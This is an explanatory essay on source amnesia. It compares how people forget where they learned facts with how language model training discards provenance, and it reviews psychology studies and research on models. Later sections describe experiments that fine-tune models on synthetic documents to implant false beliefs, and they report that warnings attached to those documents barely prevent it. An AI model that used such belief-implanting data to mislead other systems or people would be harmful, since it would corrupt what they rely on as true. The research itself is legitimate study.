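# Source amnesia and the loss of provenance in knowledge learned from text

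## What does it mean to know a fact without knowing its source?

Source amnesia is remembering a fact but not where, when or from whom one learned it. Some brain injuries cause a severe form, but healthy people experience it every day. Most adults can name the capital of France, for example, but very few can say who told them. A large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next, has a similar limitation. It can output many facts but usually cannot identify the documents they came from. The provenance of a piece of information is the record of where it came from, whether a document, an author or an event.

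Suppose an engineer read years ago in a manufacturer's handbook that a certain flange bolt takes a torque of 85 newton-metres, and a language model was trained on text that included the same handbook. A colleague asks both for the torque, and both answer 85. When the colleague asks where the number comes from, the engineer says she just knows it, and the model refers vaguely to standard engineering references. Neither can name the handbook. Whether they have the same problem depends on what we mean by lost provenance.

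### Three things "lost" can mean

In the mildest cases, the learner cannot report the source. The engineer cannot tell her colleague where she found the number, but she might still recognise the handbook's green cover, or feel sure that she read the number rather than heard it from someone. In more severe cases, she retains no trace of the source, so no cue would remind her of the handbook. In the worst cases, nobody could reconstruct the source, because no library slip, purchase order or witness connects her with the book.

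One loss does not imply another. The engineer may retain no trace of the handbook even though her old firm's loan register would quickly identify it as the source. She may also name a source confidently and be wrong, so a confident report does not prove that she retains any trace of the source.

Researchers have begun to separate what a model reports about the source of an answer from any internal trace of that source. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) tested models on 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and who wrote a book. Each question came with a one-sentence document that stated the truth, contradicted it or was irrelevant. After answering, the model was asked whether its answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. Between the answer and this follow-up question, the experiment altered the model's cache, the internal values it keeps from text it has already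 processed. The model's report depended on a state carried over from answering, rather than simply on the document still being there to consult. This state is a kind of trace, but it distinguishes only between document and no document, so it does not help identify which training text taught a model that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. The experiment also leaves open whether the state marks the evidence that was available or the evidence that the model used.

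People outside the model have to reconstruct where it learned a fact. *LUMOS* (2026) sorts a model's knowledge by whether the training corpus holds evidence of exposure to a fact and whether the model states the fact correctly. Someone with the corpus could in this way find the handbook and the page, but that would show only that the model could have learned the fact there, not that it did. The same 85 might also appear in a forum post and three catalogues, and *LUMOS* presents its path from corpus to output as a conceptual framework, not a confirmed causal chain. If the developer discarded the corpus or keeps it secret, outsiders cannot search it at all.

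The engineer could have named the handbook on the afternoon she read it but later forgot, whereas a model may lack a record of the source because nobody ever made one. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes standard training as giving each document only a start-of-sequence marker, without its web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) contrast this with human reading. People adjust what they take from a text according to where it comes from, but a model processes all documents as equivalent samples, so a joke about Apple's Tim Cook ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") is treated the same way as a biography of him. Some documents do name their own source, as a handbook does on its cover, but nothing in ordinary training requires the model to connect that title to a number two hundred pages later. "Amnesia" therefore fits the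 model only loosely, because often the model never had a record of the source.

### Where the fact sits

Psychologists and philosophers distinguish semantic memory, or memory for propositions, from episodic memory, or memory for events in one's own past. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, you can remember that Plato taught Aristotle, but you cannot remember Plato teaching Aristotle, because you were not there. A person with source amnesia typically remembers the proposition but not the episode of learning it.

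A model stores its facts in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and none is a readable entry such as "flange bolt: 85". *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) reviews research that treats the network's feed-forward layers as associative memories, in which a cue retrieves whatever training has associated with it. Editing methods can locate particular associations and change them without retraining the whole model. But locating an association does not explain how an ordinary question retrieves it. Earlier studies had solved only parts of this problem, so *From Parameters to Answers* takes it up.

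A model can also answer from a document that a user or a search tool supplies with the question. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses "parametric memory" for knowledge in the weights and "activation memory" for what the model has just read, which is held in temporary internal values and does not change the weights. A supplied document is like a handbook open on the engineer's desk, where she doesn't need to remember the source because she can look at the cover.

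Public discussion often confuses a trained model with the deployed system that uses it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects that publishers' policies make this mistake when they warn authors about models trained only up to a certain year, since authors use deployed systems, which may or may not fetch current documents. The distinction matters for provenance because a link beneath a chatbot's answer shows what the system fetched, but does not guarantee that the model relied on that text rather than on its parameters. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a main limitation of citation by retrieval, along with its inability to cite what a model learned in training.

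When a fact moves from a document into a model's parameters, more is lost than the record of its source. According to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), an edit to one stored fact does not carry over to the facts that follow from it, and a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer that B is A. The encoding also works for only one model, so developers must produce it again from the explicit records for the next generation. The paper concludes that the records must remain authoritative. A publisher can correct a table and reprint it, giving every later reader the new figure and whatever depends on it, but nobody can correct a figure stored in a model's weights with the same assurance.

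### A thin sense of "belief"

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model that says the bolt takes 85 newton-metres believes it, or believes anything at all, but most questions about provenance can be answered without settling this. For those questions, a stored fact is a claim that a model is disposed to assert and rely on, across different wordings and without a document in its context. Saying that a model "believes" the claim need mean no more than this.

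Even in this thin sense, knowing a fact requires more than giving one right answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, devised a harder test. They trained the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a falsehood as true, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Then they checked whether the model used the falsehood in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had a second model argue against the falsehood, and compared the trained model's internal representation of it with those of true statements. Plausible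 falsehoods often passed all three tests. When the researchers only put a falsehood in the model's instructions, the model used it in its work but tended to abandon it when challenged. Absurd falsehoods gave mixed results even after training. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity applied the law to physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text containing it. Having a stored fact is evidently a matter of degree, and whether a model relies on the fact can depend on the setting.

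Behaviour alone can also provide a measure of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in a given domain, asking for a probability, a decision or a bet at stated odds. If a model acts as though it holds a belief about a case, a single number for its degree of belief should predict the responses that the researchers held back. For highly capable models it did, with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 means that every prediction falls in the right order. Weaker models scored much lower. The cases were judgements about a patient's kidneys or a player's hidden role in a game, which are quite different from a remembered torque value, and Smolin and Wilder set aside whether a state that predicts behaviour in this way is genuine belief. Their result does suggest that the concept of belief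 is useful for predicting what the best models will do.

### Justification and defeat

Whether it is reasonable to keep believing a claim after losing its source depends on whether the belief is still justified. A belief is justified if it is based on something that tends to lead to the truth, such as evidence, sound reasoning or a reliable process. The engineer's belief was justified when she read the figure in a reputable handbook. It would not have been justified if she had drawn the number from a hat, even if that number had been 85.

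Much justification is provisional. Frise (2023), in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, describes prima facie justification as justification that is enough as long as the believer has no reason to doubt the belief or its justification. The engineer may rely on her figure of 85 until somebody gives her a reason not to.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists hold that justification depends only on the believer's mental life, so two people who are mentally alike are equally justified. Externalists hold that facts outside the mind can also make a difference, such as whether the process that produced the belief is reliable. Suppose you believe there are boxes in your basement, but a neighbour has stolen them without your noticing. An internalist would say you are as justified as you were before the theft. An externalist can say that your justification also depends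 on what is actually in the basement, or on how reliably you form such beliefs.

Forgetting the source sharpens the disagreement. Another engineer might also answer 85, with the same confidence and no memory of where the number came from, but have picked it up from a prank post on a forum. The two engineers are equally justified if only their present states of mind count, but they may not be if the history of a belief counts too. This dispute over history is separate from the one between internalists and externalists, because some internalists, as Frise notes, also count a believer's past states of mind. Preservationists think history counts, since they hold that a justified belief keeps its prima facie justification for as long as memory retains the belief.

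A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens justification. *Defeasible Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, outlines John Pollock's theory, which distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and the owner tells her there are no sheep in it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's evidence does not support the claim. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

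For the engineer, a bench test in which the bolt shears at 70 newton-metres would be a rebutting defeater, because it is direct evidence against the number. She could act on it whatever she remembered about the number's source. News that the handbook's compiler never checked the tables would be an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the handbook's support for the number. That news would give her reason to doubt the number only if she had some reason to think the number came from the handbook.

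### What a source is good for

If the engineer knows the source, she can judge how reliable the claim is. She can trust a manufacturer's table over a forum post, and she can count two apparent confirmations as one if both come from the same table. She can also reopen the page to check whether 85 applied to dry threads or oiled ones. Khalifa and colleagues want models to cite their training documents partly for this reason. They note that developers train models on web text that is often inaccurate or out of date, so users need a way to verify the output. They also mention copyright, since writers get no credit for what a model learned from their work if nobody can trace it back to that work.

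Someone who has forgotten where a belief came from also may not know to withdraw it when the source proves unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mark, who believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter, an expert, thinks so. Mark later discovers that the opinion was John's, and John knows little about computers. Mark can now drop the belief because he remembers that it rested on Peter's word. If he had remembered only the conclusion, he would not have seen that the news affected it. Similarly, the engineer may read and accept the publisher's recall of its torque tables and still tighten the next bolt to 85, because she doesn't remember that the figure came from them.

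## What is source amnesia in people, and what does it do when a source is discredited?

Psychologists first studied source amnesia in hypnotised volunteers and in patients with brain damage, who can forget the source of a fact within minutes. Evans and Thorn named the condition in *Two Types of Posthypnotic Amnesia* (1966). In their experiment, according to *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging* (Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues, 1991), an experimenter read three obscure facts to people under hypnosis. Some later recalled one or more of the facts but did not remember that the experimenter was the source.

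To test whether hypnotised people who show source amnesia are just playing along, Evans asked people who were hard to hypnotise to fake being hypnotised (*Contextual Forgetting*, 1979). The fakers did not show source amnesia, presumably because people pretending to have forgotten a lesson also pretend to have forgotten what it taught.

Doctors had seen the same thing in patients decades earlier. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder associated with alcoholism. A few minutes after he read her a story, she could give some of its details, but she flatly denied that anyone had read to her and said the ideas had just passed through her mind. Cases like hers are hard to interpret. Healthy people also remember one part of an event and forget another, and Claparède's patient had only one possible source to forget, so nobody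 could tell whether her errors differed in kind from those of healthy people.

### Invented facts and two experimenters

Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, distinguished two kinds of mistake people make about where they learned a fact. They made up facts that nobody could have learned elsewhere, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, and had two experimenters take turns presenting them. If a person later recalled a fact but named the wrong experimenter, the mistake counted as source forgetting. It counted as source amnesia only if the person failed to remember that either experimenter had supplied the fact and attributed it to a guess or a newspaper.

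Eight patients with severe memory disorders took part, with conditions including early Alzheimer's disease, encephalitis and head injury. One of two experimenters asked a question and supplied the answer, then one of them asked it again after either one or four other questions, a delay of a few minutes at most. The list also contained easy questions about real facts, such as what Al Capone did, so that "I learned it at school" was sometimes the right answer. A second experiment gave 54 invented facts to 24 university students and tested half of them after twenty minutes and half after a week. After a week the students recalled about as many facts as the patients had, so the two groups' memory for sources could be compared fairly.

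| | Facts recalled | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Neither experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, within minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, after 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, after a week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

The last three columns count only the facts that people recalled. Weak memory in general can't explain the patients' results, because the students' memory for the facts had become just as weak, yet they still nearly always knew they had learned them in the laboratory. Over the week, the students forgot which of two women had told them the facts. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups did different tasks. Schacter and colleagues also allow that healthy people might show as much source amnesia after months or years. For example, few people remember who first told them that George Washington was the first American president.

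When patients failed to identify the source, they said in 70 percent of cases that they had guessed the answer or worked it out. In the rest, they named a false source. One woman, for example, correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats but said she had read it in a newspaper.

The amount of source amnesia varied from 6 percent of recalled facts in one patient to all of them in another. Schacter and colleagues noticed that it was greater in patients who did badly on two tests sensitive to damage in the frontal lobes of the brain. One test involves sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing, and the other involves listing words that start with a given letter. The correlation was 0.74, but the same scores did not significantly predict how many facts a patient recalled. This evidence was only suggestive, because there were just eight patients and the researchers looked for the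 pattern afterwards. They followed it up by testing four patients who sorted cards equally badly but had no severe memory disorder. These four recalled only 17 percent of the facts, but they never attributed a recalled fact to a source outside the experiment.

Later work gives the frontal lobes a larger role. A University of Ottawa thesis, *Source amnesia in patients with frontal lobe damage*, used similar invented facts and found that patients with frontal lesions recalled them as well as healthy people did but tended to make more errors about the source. Some patients with damage on the right had more trouble saying who had presented a fact, and some with damage on the left had more trouble saying where they had learned it. *Control the source*, a study of patients with lesions in one frontal region, summarises the wider literature similarly: frontal damage impairs memory for sources but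 has little or no effect on memory for the items themselves, whereas damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, impairs both. Results from four patients are weak evidence against this, but they do suggest that frontal damage alone rarely causes amnesia as complete as that of Claparède's patient.

### Everyday source errors

Healthy adults easily forget where they learned something when nothing makes the source stand out. In a 1977 experiment that Schacter and colleagues cite, Brown, Deffenbacher and Sturgill showed students photographs of faces in two different rooms. Two days later, the students were right 96 percent of the time when picking out the faces they had seen, but only 58 percent of the time when naming the room, where guessing would have given 50 percent. An eyewitness could likewise be sure that a face is familiar but wrong about whether they saw it at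 the crime or in a police photograph.

*Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* reports that age impairs source memory more than memory for items. The 1991 experiment on ageing shows that this does not hold in every condition. Its 40 older participants, aged 69 on average, and 40 younger ones watched a video of a man and a woman reading invented facts about celebrities. The researchers then showed the video more times to additional older participants, until they recalled as many facts as the younger group. These additional participants were still worse than the younger group at naming the speaker when each speaker had read a long block of facts, but not when the two speakers had alternated at random.

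Young children can forget the occasion on which they learned something almost at once. In *Children's Understanding of Knowledge Acquisition* (1994), Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett taught four- and five-year-olds new facts and then asked how long they had known them. Many children, especially the four-year-olds, said they had always known them. Part of the difficulty may be conceptual, because it is often unclear what counts as a source. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* gives the example of someone who watches a weather report and concludes that it will rain tomorrow. The source of that belief could be the map, the presenter's word or an inference from both.

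### How people work out where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the main theory of these errors, the source-monitoring framework, in *Source Monitoring*. Its central claim is that a memory usually has no label giving its source. When people say where they learned something, they are mostly judging from whatever else comes to mind with the memory. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell describe the steps in this judgement in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*.

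An event has many features, such as a place, a voice, colours, a mood and the person's thoughts at the time. The brain stores some of them and binds them together, and the hippocampus has a central role in this. Later, a cue brings some of these features back, and the person compares them with what memories from different sources are usually like. A memory of something seen tends to have more visual and spatial detail, while a memory of something imagined tends to contain more trace of the effort of imagining it. *Monitoring what is real* suggests that a person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio and not on television.

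People usually make this judgement quickly and without noticing. Sometimes they check it more slowly against other things they know. You may have a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, for example, and then remember that Frank was out of town that week. How carefully people check depends on how much a mistake would matter, and they don't check most everyday memories at all.

When people can't remember where they learned something, they guess a plausible source. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, people attribute a statement to a left-wing newspaper because it matches the newspaper's politics. Such guesses are right as long as sources behave as expected. Suppose the engineer remembers a column of printed numbers along with her torque figure, but no voice. She can infer that she read the figure, and since torque figures generally come from handbooks, she will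 probably say she read it in one. Her colleague, who picked up the same figure from a prank post, may reason the same way. A plausible claim from a bad source looks like something a good source would publish, so people who guess from plausibility will tend to attribute it to a better source than the one it came from.

The framework explains correct and incorrect attributions by the same mechanism, so it predicts more errors when the stored features are weaker, the sources are more alike or the standard of judgement is looser. Experiments support this prediction. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that inattention during learning damages source memory more than recognition of the item, and that similar sources are harder to tell apart. The framework can also explain the frontal patients, who may have kept the fact and some of its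 features but evaluated those features poorly.

It also predicts that people will remember things that never happened if a thought is vivid enough to be mistaken for a perception. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle", because the word came to mind while they listened. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. In both cases, people mistake their own thought for something they heard.

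Cryptomnesia is the opposite mistake, in which a person takes a remembered idea for a new one of their own. Brown and Murphy demonstrated it in 1989 by having groups of four students take turns naming members of a category. Each student then tried to recall their own answers, and finally to think of new ones that nobody had given. According to a textbook account quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75 percent of participants gave at least one of somebody else's answers when recalling their own, and 70 percent did so when producing new ones. These errors occurred in only 3 to 9 percent of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), but each student had many chances to make one.

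The rate of plagiarism depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a computer partner to find words in letter puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. Three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that people's tendency to claim others' ideas varied with how similar the sources were, with distraction and with the setting in which they tried to remember, as one would expect if the error comes from poor source monitoring. Vanity seems to explain little of the error, since people also credit their own answers to their partners.

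Cryptomnesia matters when a source is discredited because people who think they worked something out themselves, as many of the amnesic patients did, have no reason to consider a publisher's recall notice. People who think they must have read it somewhere can still wonder whether the source was reliable.

### When the discredit wears off

A discredited claim can survive in two ways. The engineer may fail to connect the withdrawal of the torque tables with her figure of 85, or she may know that 85 came from those tables and keep relying on it. Reminding her where the figure came from should help only in the first case.

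The sleeper effect is the best-known case in which people connect what they read with its source and later lose that connection. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles on topics such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. They attributed the submarine article to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across the topics, a net 23 percent of students shifted towards the article's position when the source was credible, compared with under 7 percent when it was untrustworthy. Both groups learned the content equally well. Four weeks later the credible sources no longer had an advantage, because agreement had fallen among students who had read a trusted source and risen among those who had read a distrusted one.

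Hovland and Weiss proposed that the students had stopped associating the content with its source, rather than simply forgetting the source, so the argument came to mind without the reason for distrusting it. Kelman and Hovland tested this in *"Reinstatement" of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change* (1953). High-school students heard a talk in favour of treating young offenders leniently, from a speaker introduced either as a judge or as a man with a criminal record. Three weeks later, the speaker's identity no longer made much difference to the students' opinions unless the experimenters reminded them who had spoken. The students were evidently still willing to discount the disreputable speaker, but weren't thinking of him when they gave their opinion.

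For some time psychologists doubted that the sleeper effect was real. The gap in agreement between messages from good and bad sources can close merely because people forget what the good source taught them. A true sleeper effect requires agreement with the bad source's message to rise over time. Gillig and Greenwald's 1974 paper, *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, reported no such rise in seven experiments. Gruder, Cook and colleagues obtained one in 1978 by making sure that the message was persuasive and that the discrediting information strongly suppressed its effect at first, since agreement can recover only if it has been lowered.

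Greenwald later helped to revive the sleeper effect. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues, 1988) reported 17 experiments. The effect appeared reliably when people noted the important arguments as they read, learned only afterwards that the message was untrustworthy, and then immediately rated the communicator's trustworthiness. The researchers also offered a different explanation, that the message and the discrediting information both have an effect from the start, but the effect of the discrediting information decays faster. Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), found similar conditions. Persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the discrediting information had a strong initial impact, and it grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned of the problem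 after reading it.

The sleeper effect exists but needs rather special conditions, so not every discredited claim will gain believers over time. However, the discredit is most likely to wear off when people read something carefully and only afterwards learn that its author is unreliable, which is common. The engineer is in a worse position than any of these students, who learned about the bad source within minutes, while they still knew which message it applied to. She hears about the handbook years later and may never discount the figure, even temporarily.

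Warnings about the claim itself can also lose their effect. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues told older and younger adults that certain health claims were false. Repeating the warning helped older adults remember soon afterwards that a claim was false, but after three days it made them more likely to remember the claim as true. The claim still felt familiar, but they had forgotten the context in which they heard it, and familiarity alone seems to have made it seem true.

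### When people know and still do not revise

In belief perseverance, a belief survives the complete discrediting of its original evidence. *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports a case that forgetting cannot explain. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received scores unrelated to their answers. Some were told they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others only 10. The experimenters then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance, but participants given high scores still rated their own ability higher than those given low scores did. In a second experiment, observers who had watched the session and overheard the explanation made the same mistake about the participants.

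The participants knew where their belief about their own ability had come from, since they had received the score shortly before. They probably failed to revise the belief because they had meanwhile found other support for it. Someone who hears that she is good at spotting fake notes may recall that she is sensitive to other people's moods, and learning that the score was fake doesn't make that memory less convincing. Anderson, Lepper and Ross found evidence for this in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980). They gave people case histories suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, or worse ones, and later revealed that the cases were fictitious. People kept the theory they had been given, and those who had written an explanation of why it might be true held it more firmly.

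Perseverance can therefore be partly reasonable if the belief has gained independent support. But the experimenters assigned scores at random, and people given opposite scores ended up with opposite beliefs, so at least one group was wrong to be confident. Both groups had also looked for support only after receiving a worthless score, which shaped what they looked for. The philosopher Gilbert Harman later used these studies to argue about what people should do when they don't keep track of their reasons. In the suicide-note study, an ordinary account of the deception was not enough to remove participants' false beliefs about themselves, but a fuller debriefing that also described perseverance generally did.

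The continued influence effect is a similar failure with news reports instead of test scores. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet near where the fire started. A later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Many readers could report the correction when asked about it directly, but still mentioned the paint when asked why the fire had produced so much smoke. It made little difference whether the correction came immediately or several messages later.

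Readers relied on the paint much less when the messages also reported materials suggesting arson, which gave them another explanation. Johnson and Seifert's readers had used the paint to make sense of the smoke and the explosions, and the correction left these unexplained. A reader with no other explanation for the smoke is likely to fall back on the paint. This failure to revise is not always deliberate, because a reader may accept the correction but not think of it while answering a question about smoke. Such a reader still remembers the correction and would probably apply it if asked directly whether there was any paint.

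Other people keep their original belief because they do not believe the correction. O'Rear and Radvansky found in *Failure to Accept Retractions* (2020) that this accounts for part of the continued influence effect. Their doubt can be sensible, because a retraction is also testimony. If an official first says that the closet held paint and then says that it was empty, readers may wonder which statement to trust. In *Correcting Erroneous Inferences in Memory* (2013), Guillory and Geraci used a story about a politician accused of taking a bribe. They found that a retraction worked better when its source was trustworthy, and that the source's expertise mattered less.

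Trust also shaped reactions to real news. In *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation*, Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues (2005) asked people in three countries about reports from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some of which the media had later retracted. Australians and Germans discounted the retracted reports, but Americans did not. The researchers linked the difference to Australians' and Germans' greater suspicion of the official reasons for the war.

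Most of these studies test the effect of retracting a claim, but *Don't Believe Them!* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of discrediting its source. Participants read reports of fictional events that contained misinformation, and in one experiment learned straight afterwards that the person behind it had a conflict of interest. This made them rely on the misinformation less. Discrediting the source and correcting the claim together worked best.

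That result is encouraging for someone who has just read the claim and still knows who made it. An engineer who has forgotten that her figure came from the handbook could rely only on the correction, which would also give her another figure to use.

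## How does training on text separate a fact from its source?

Training stores facts in a model's weights through a long series of small corrections, and it normally keeps no record of which text caused which correction. A program cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to each token, given the ones before it. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. For a document with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

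$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a line in the engineer's handbook reads "flange bolt: 85". If the model gave 85 a probability of 1 percent, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. At 90 percent, it adds only 0.1. The loss depends only on the text and the weights, so a source can affect it only if something in the text indicates what the source is.

Next, the program calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this for a batch of many documents at once. If $g_k$ is the gradient for batch $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the size of the step, the update rule is

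$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \eta_k g_k$$

and after $N$ batches the weights are

$$\theta_N = \theta_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{N} \eta_k g_k$$

In practice, developers use versions of this rule that rescale each step according to earlier gradients and often shrink the weights a little. The final weights are still the starting weights plus a long sum of corrections. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles in 10,000 steps of about four million tokens each. At that scale, a line in a torque table would be a few of the roughly four million tokens used to compute one correction.

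Some provenance disappears before training starts. Standard training leaves out web addresses, which Mukherjee and colleagues point out often reveal a page's country and the outlet that published it. Programs also cut long documents into pieces that fit the model's context window, which was 2,048 tokens in this case. A handbook's cover and its torque table would therefore usually enter training as separate examples.

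### A fact stored as one number

Imagine that a single weight $w$ stores the link between the flange bolt and the number 85. It starts at 0, and the closer it gets to 1, the more reliably the model answers 85. Let the loss each time the model reads the claim be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-w)^2$, and let the step size be 0.1. The gradient is then $-(1-w)$, so each reading closes a tenth of the remaining gap:

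$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1-w)$$

After $n$ readings the weight is $1 - 0.9^n$. If the model reads the claim ten times in copies of the handbook and twice in forum posts, the weight ends at about 0.72. Swapping the two counts gives the same weight, and the order of the readings makes no difference. Nobody could therefore tell these histories apart by inspecting the weight.

The difference matters if the publisher withdraws the handbook. Without the handbook, ten forum posts would have brought the weight to 0.65, but two would have brought it only to 0.19. A weight of 0.72 is compatible with both histories, so it doesn't show how far the model should now lower its confidence.

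Even someone who had saved every correction could not remove the handbook's influence by subtracting its corrections. Suppose the ten handbook readings came first and raised the weight to 0.65. The two forum posts then added only 0.07, because less of the gap remained. Subtracting the handbook's corrections would leave 0.07, but without the handbook in training, the weight would have been 0.19.

### What a large network can keep

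In a real model, each document changes many weights at once. The corrections that train it to produce the number 85 also train it on the abbreviations, column headings and units around the number. Two models that answer 85 equally often may therefore differ in ways that depend on the documents they were trained on. For example, one might be more likely to answer 85 when a question looks like a line from a handbook.

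Information about who wrote a text is available to a model while it reads. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) gave language models newspaper articles by 13 authors and recorded the models' activations, which are their temporary internal values. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from the activations. In the models' later layers, the probes identified who wrote new articles with 100 percent accuracy. This means that a correction can depend on the author's style, but it does not show that a model still associates a fact with its author once the article is gone.

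Names that appear often in the training text can also become useful cues. Gao and colleagues cite work by Weller and colleagues (2024), who found that adding words like "according to Wikipedia" to a prompt improves a model's performance. The model has evidently learned something about what text from Wikipedia is like. But the user supplies the name, so the result doesn't show that the model could name Wikipedia as the source of a particular fact.

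Models can also keep a trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that earlier training could not help. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, on one group after another. A probe could then distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, even for people not in the probe's own training data.

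Krasheninnikov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. This training didn't reward keeping the groups apart, but the probe was still about 63 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50. They suggest that training puts no pressure on a model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the training objective. A network with a billion weights has room for such a distinction, unlike the single weight in the toy example.

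This trace is a poor substitute for provenance. It depends on both when the model learned something and how much it trained on it. A group that got 15 passes instead of 5 looked more recent. When the researchers mixed the groups from the start, probes could not tell them apart at all. That is closer to how developers usually train models on web text, where a handbook and a prank post may well be in the same batch.

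### When a document carries its own warning

Slocum and colleagues, who taught a model false baking advice, noticed that disclaimers at the start of training documents did little to prevent the model from believing the documents' false claims, even though a model learns to predict a document's warnings along with its claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues later tested this much more thoroughly in *Negation Neglect* (May 2026).

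Researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the claim was false. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents for one claim at a time, then asked it 50 questions about that claim, some of which tested whether it was only repeating the documents.

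| What the model had seen | Average rate of belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| None of the documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in its prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in fine-tuning | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in fine-tuning | 92.4% |

The model mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings. But when it was fine-tuned on the same documents, the warnings made almost no difference. Belief remained about as high even when a warning came right before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Naming the real winner of the race, or giving the true version of the other stories, helped more, but belief still averaged 39.9 percent.

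Other labels did no better. A smaller Qwen model's rate of belief in the claims rose from 12 percent before fine-tuning to more than 97 percent afterwards with each of four other kinds of label, including some that described the story as fiction and others that gave the claim a 3 percent chance of being true. This is discouraging for provenance, because a note that a passage came from an unreliable source would also be a label.

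Putting the negation in the same sentence as the claim worked much better. When documents stated that Ed Sheeran did not win the race, the model mostly learned that he did not. Belief was 0 percent for one of the two claims tested this way and 7 percent for the other, that an invented man called Brennan Holloway is a dentist. When asked directly, the model answered that he was not a dentist, but it still tended to fill a gap in a sentence about him with "dentist". Many sentences in the training documents had his name and that word close together, and belief fell to 1.6 percent when the researchers left words about dentistry out of the training loss.

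The difference may be partly due to how the loss works. When the model trains on "Ed Sheeran did not win", it learns to produce the denial itself. When the denial is in a separate warning, the model still learns to produce "Ed Sheeran won", along with hundreds of other words that treat his victory as real. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) raises the possibility that warnings fail because they make up so few of a document's tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the warning around every mention of the claim did not help.

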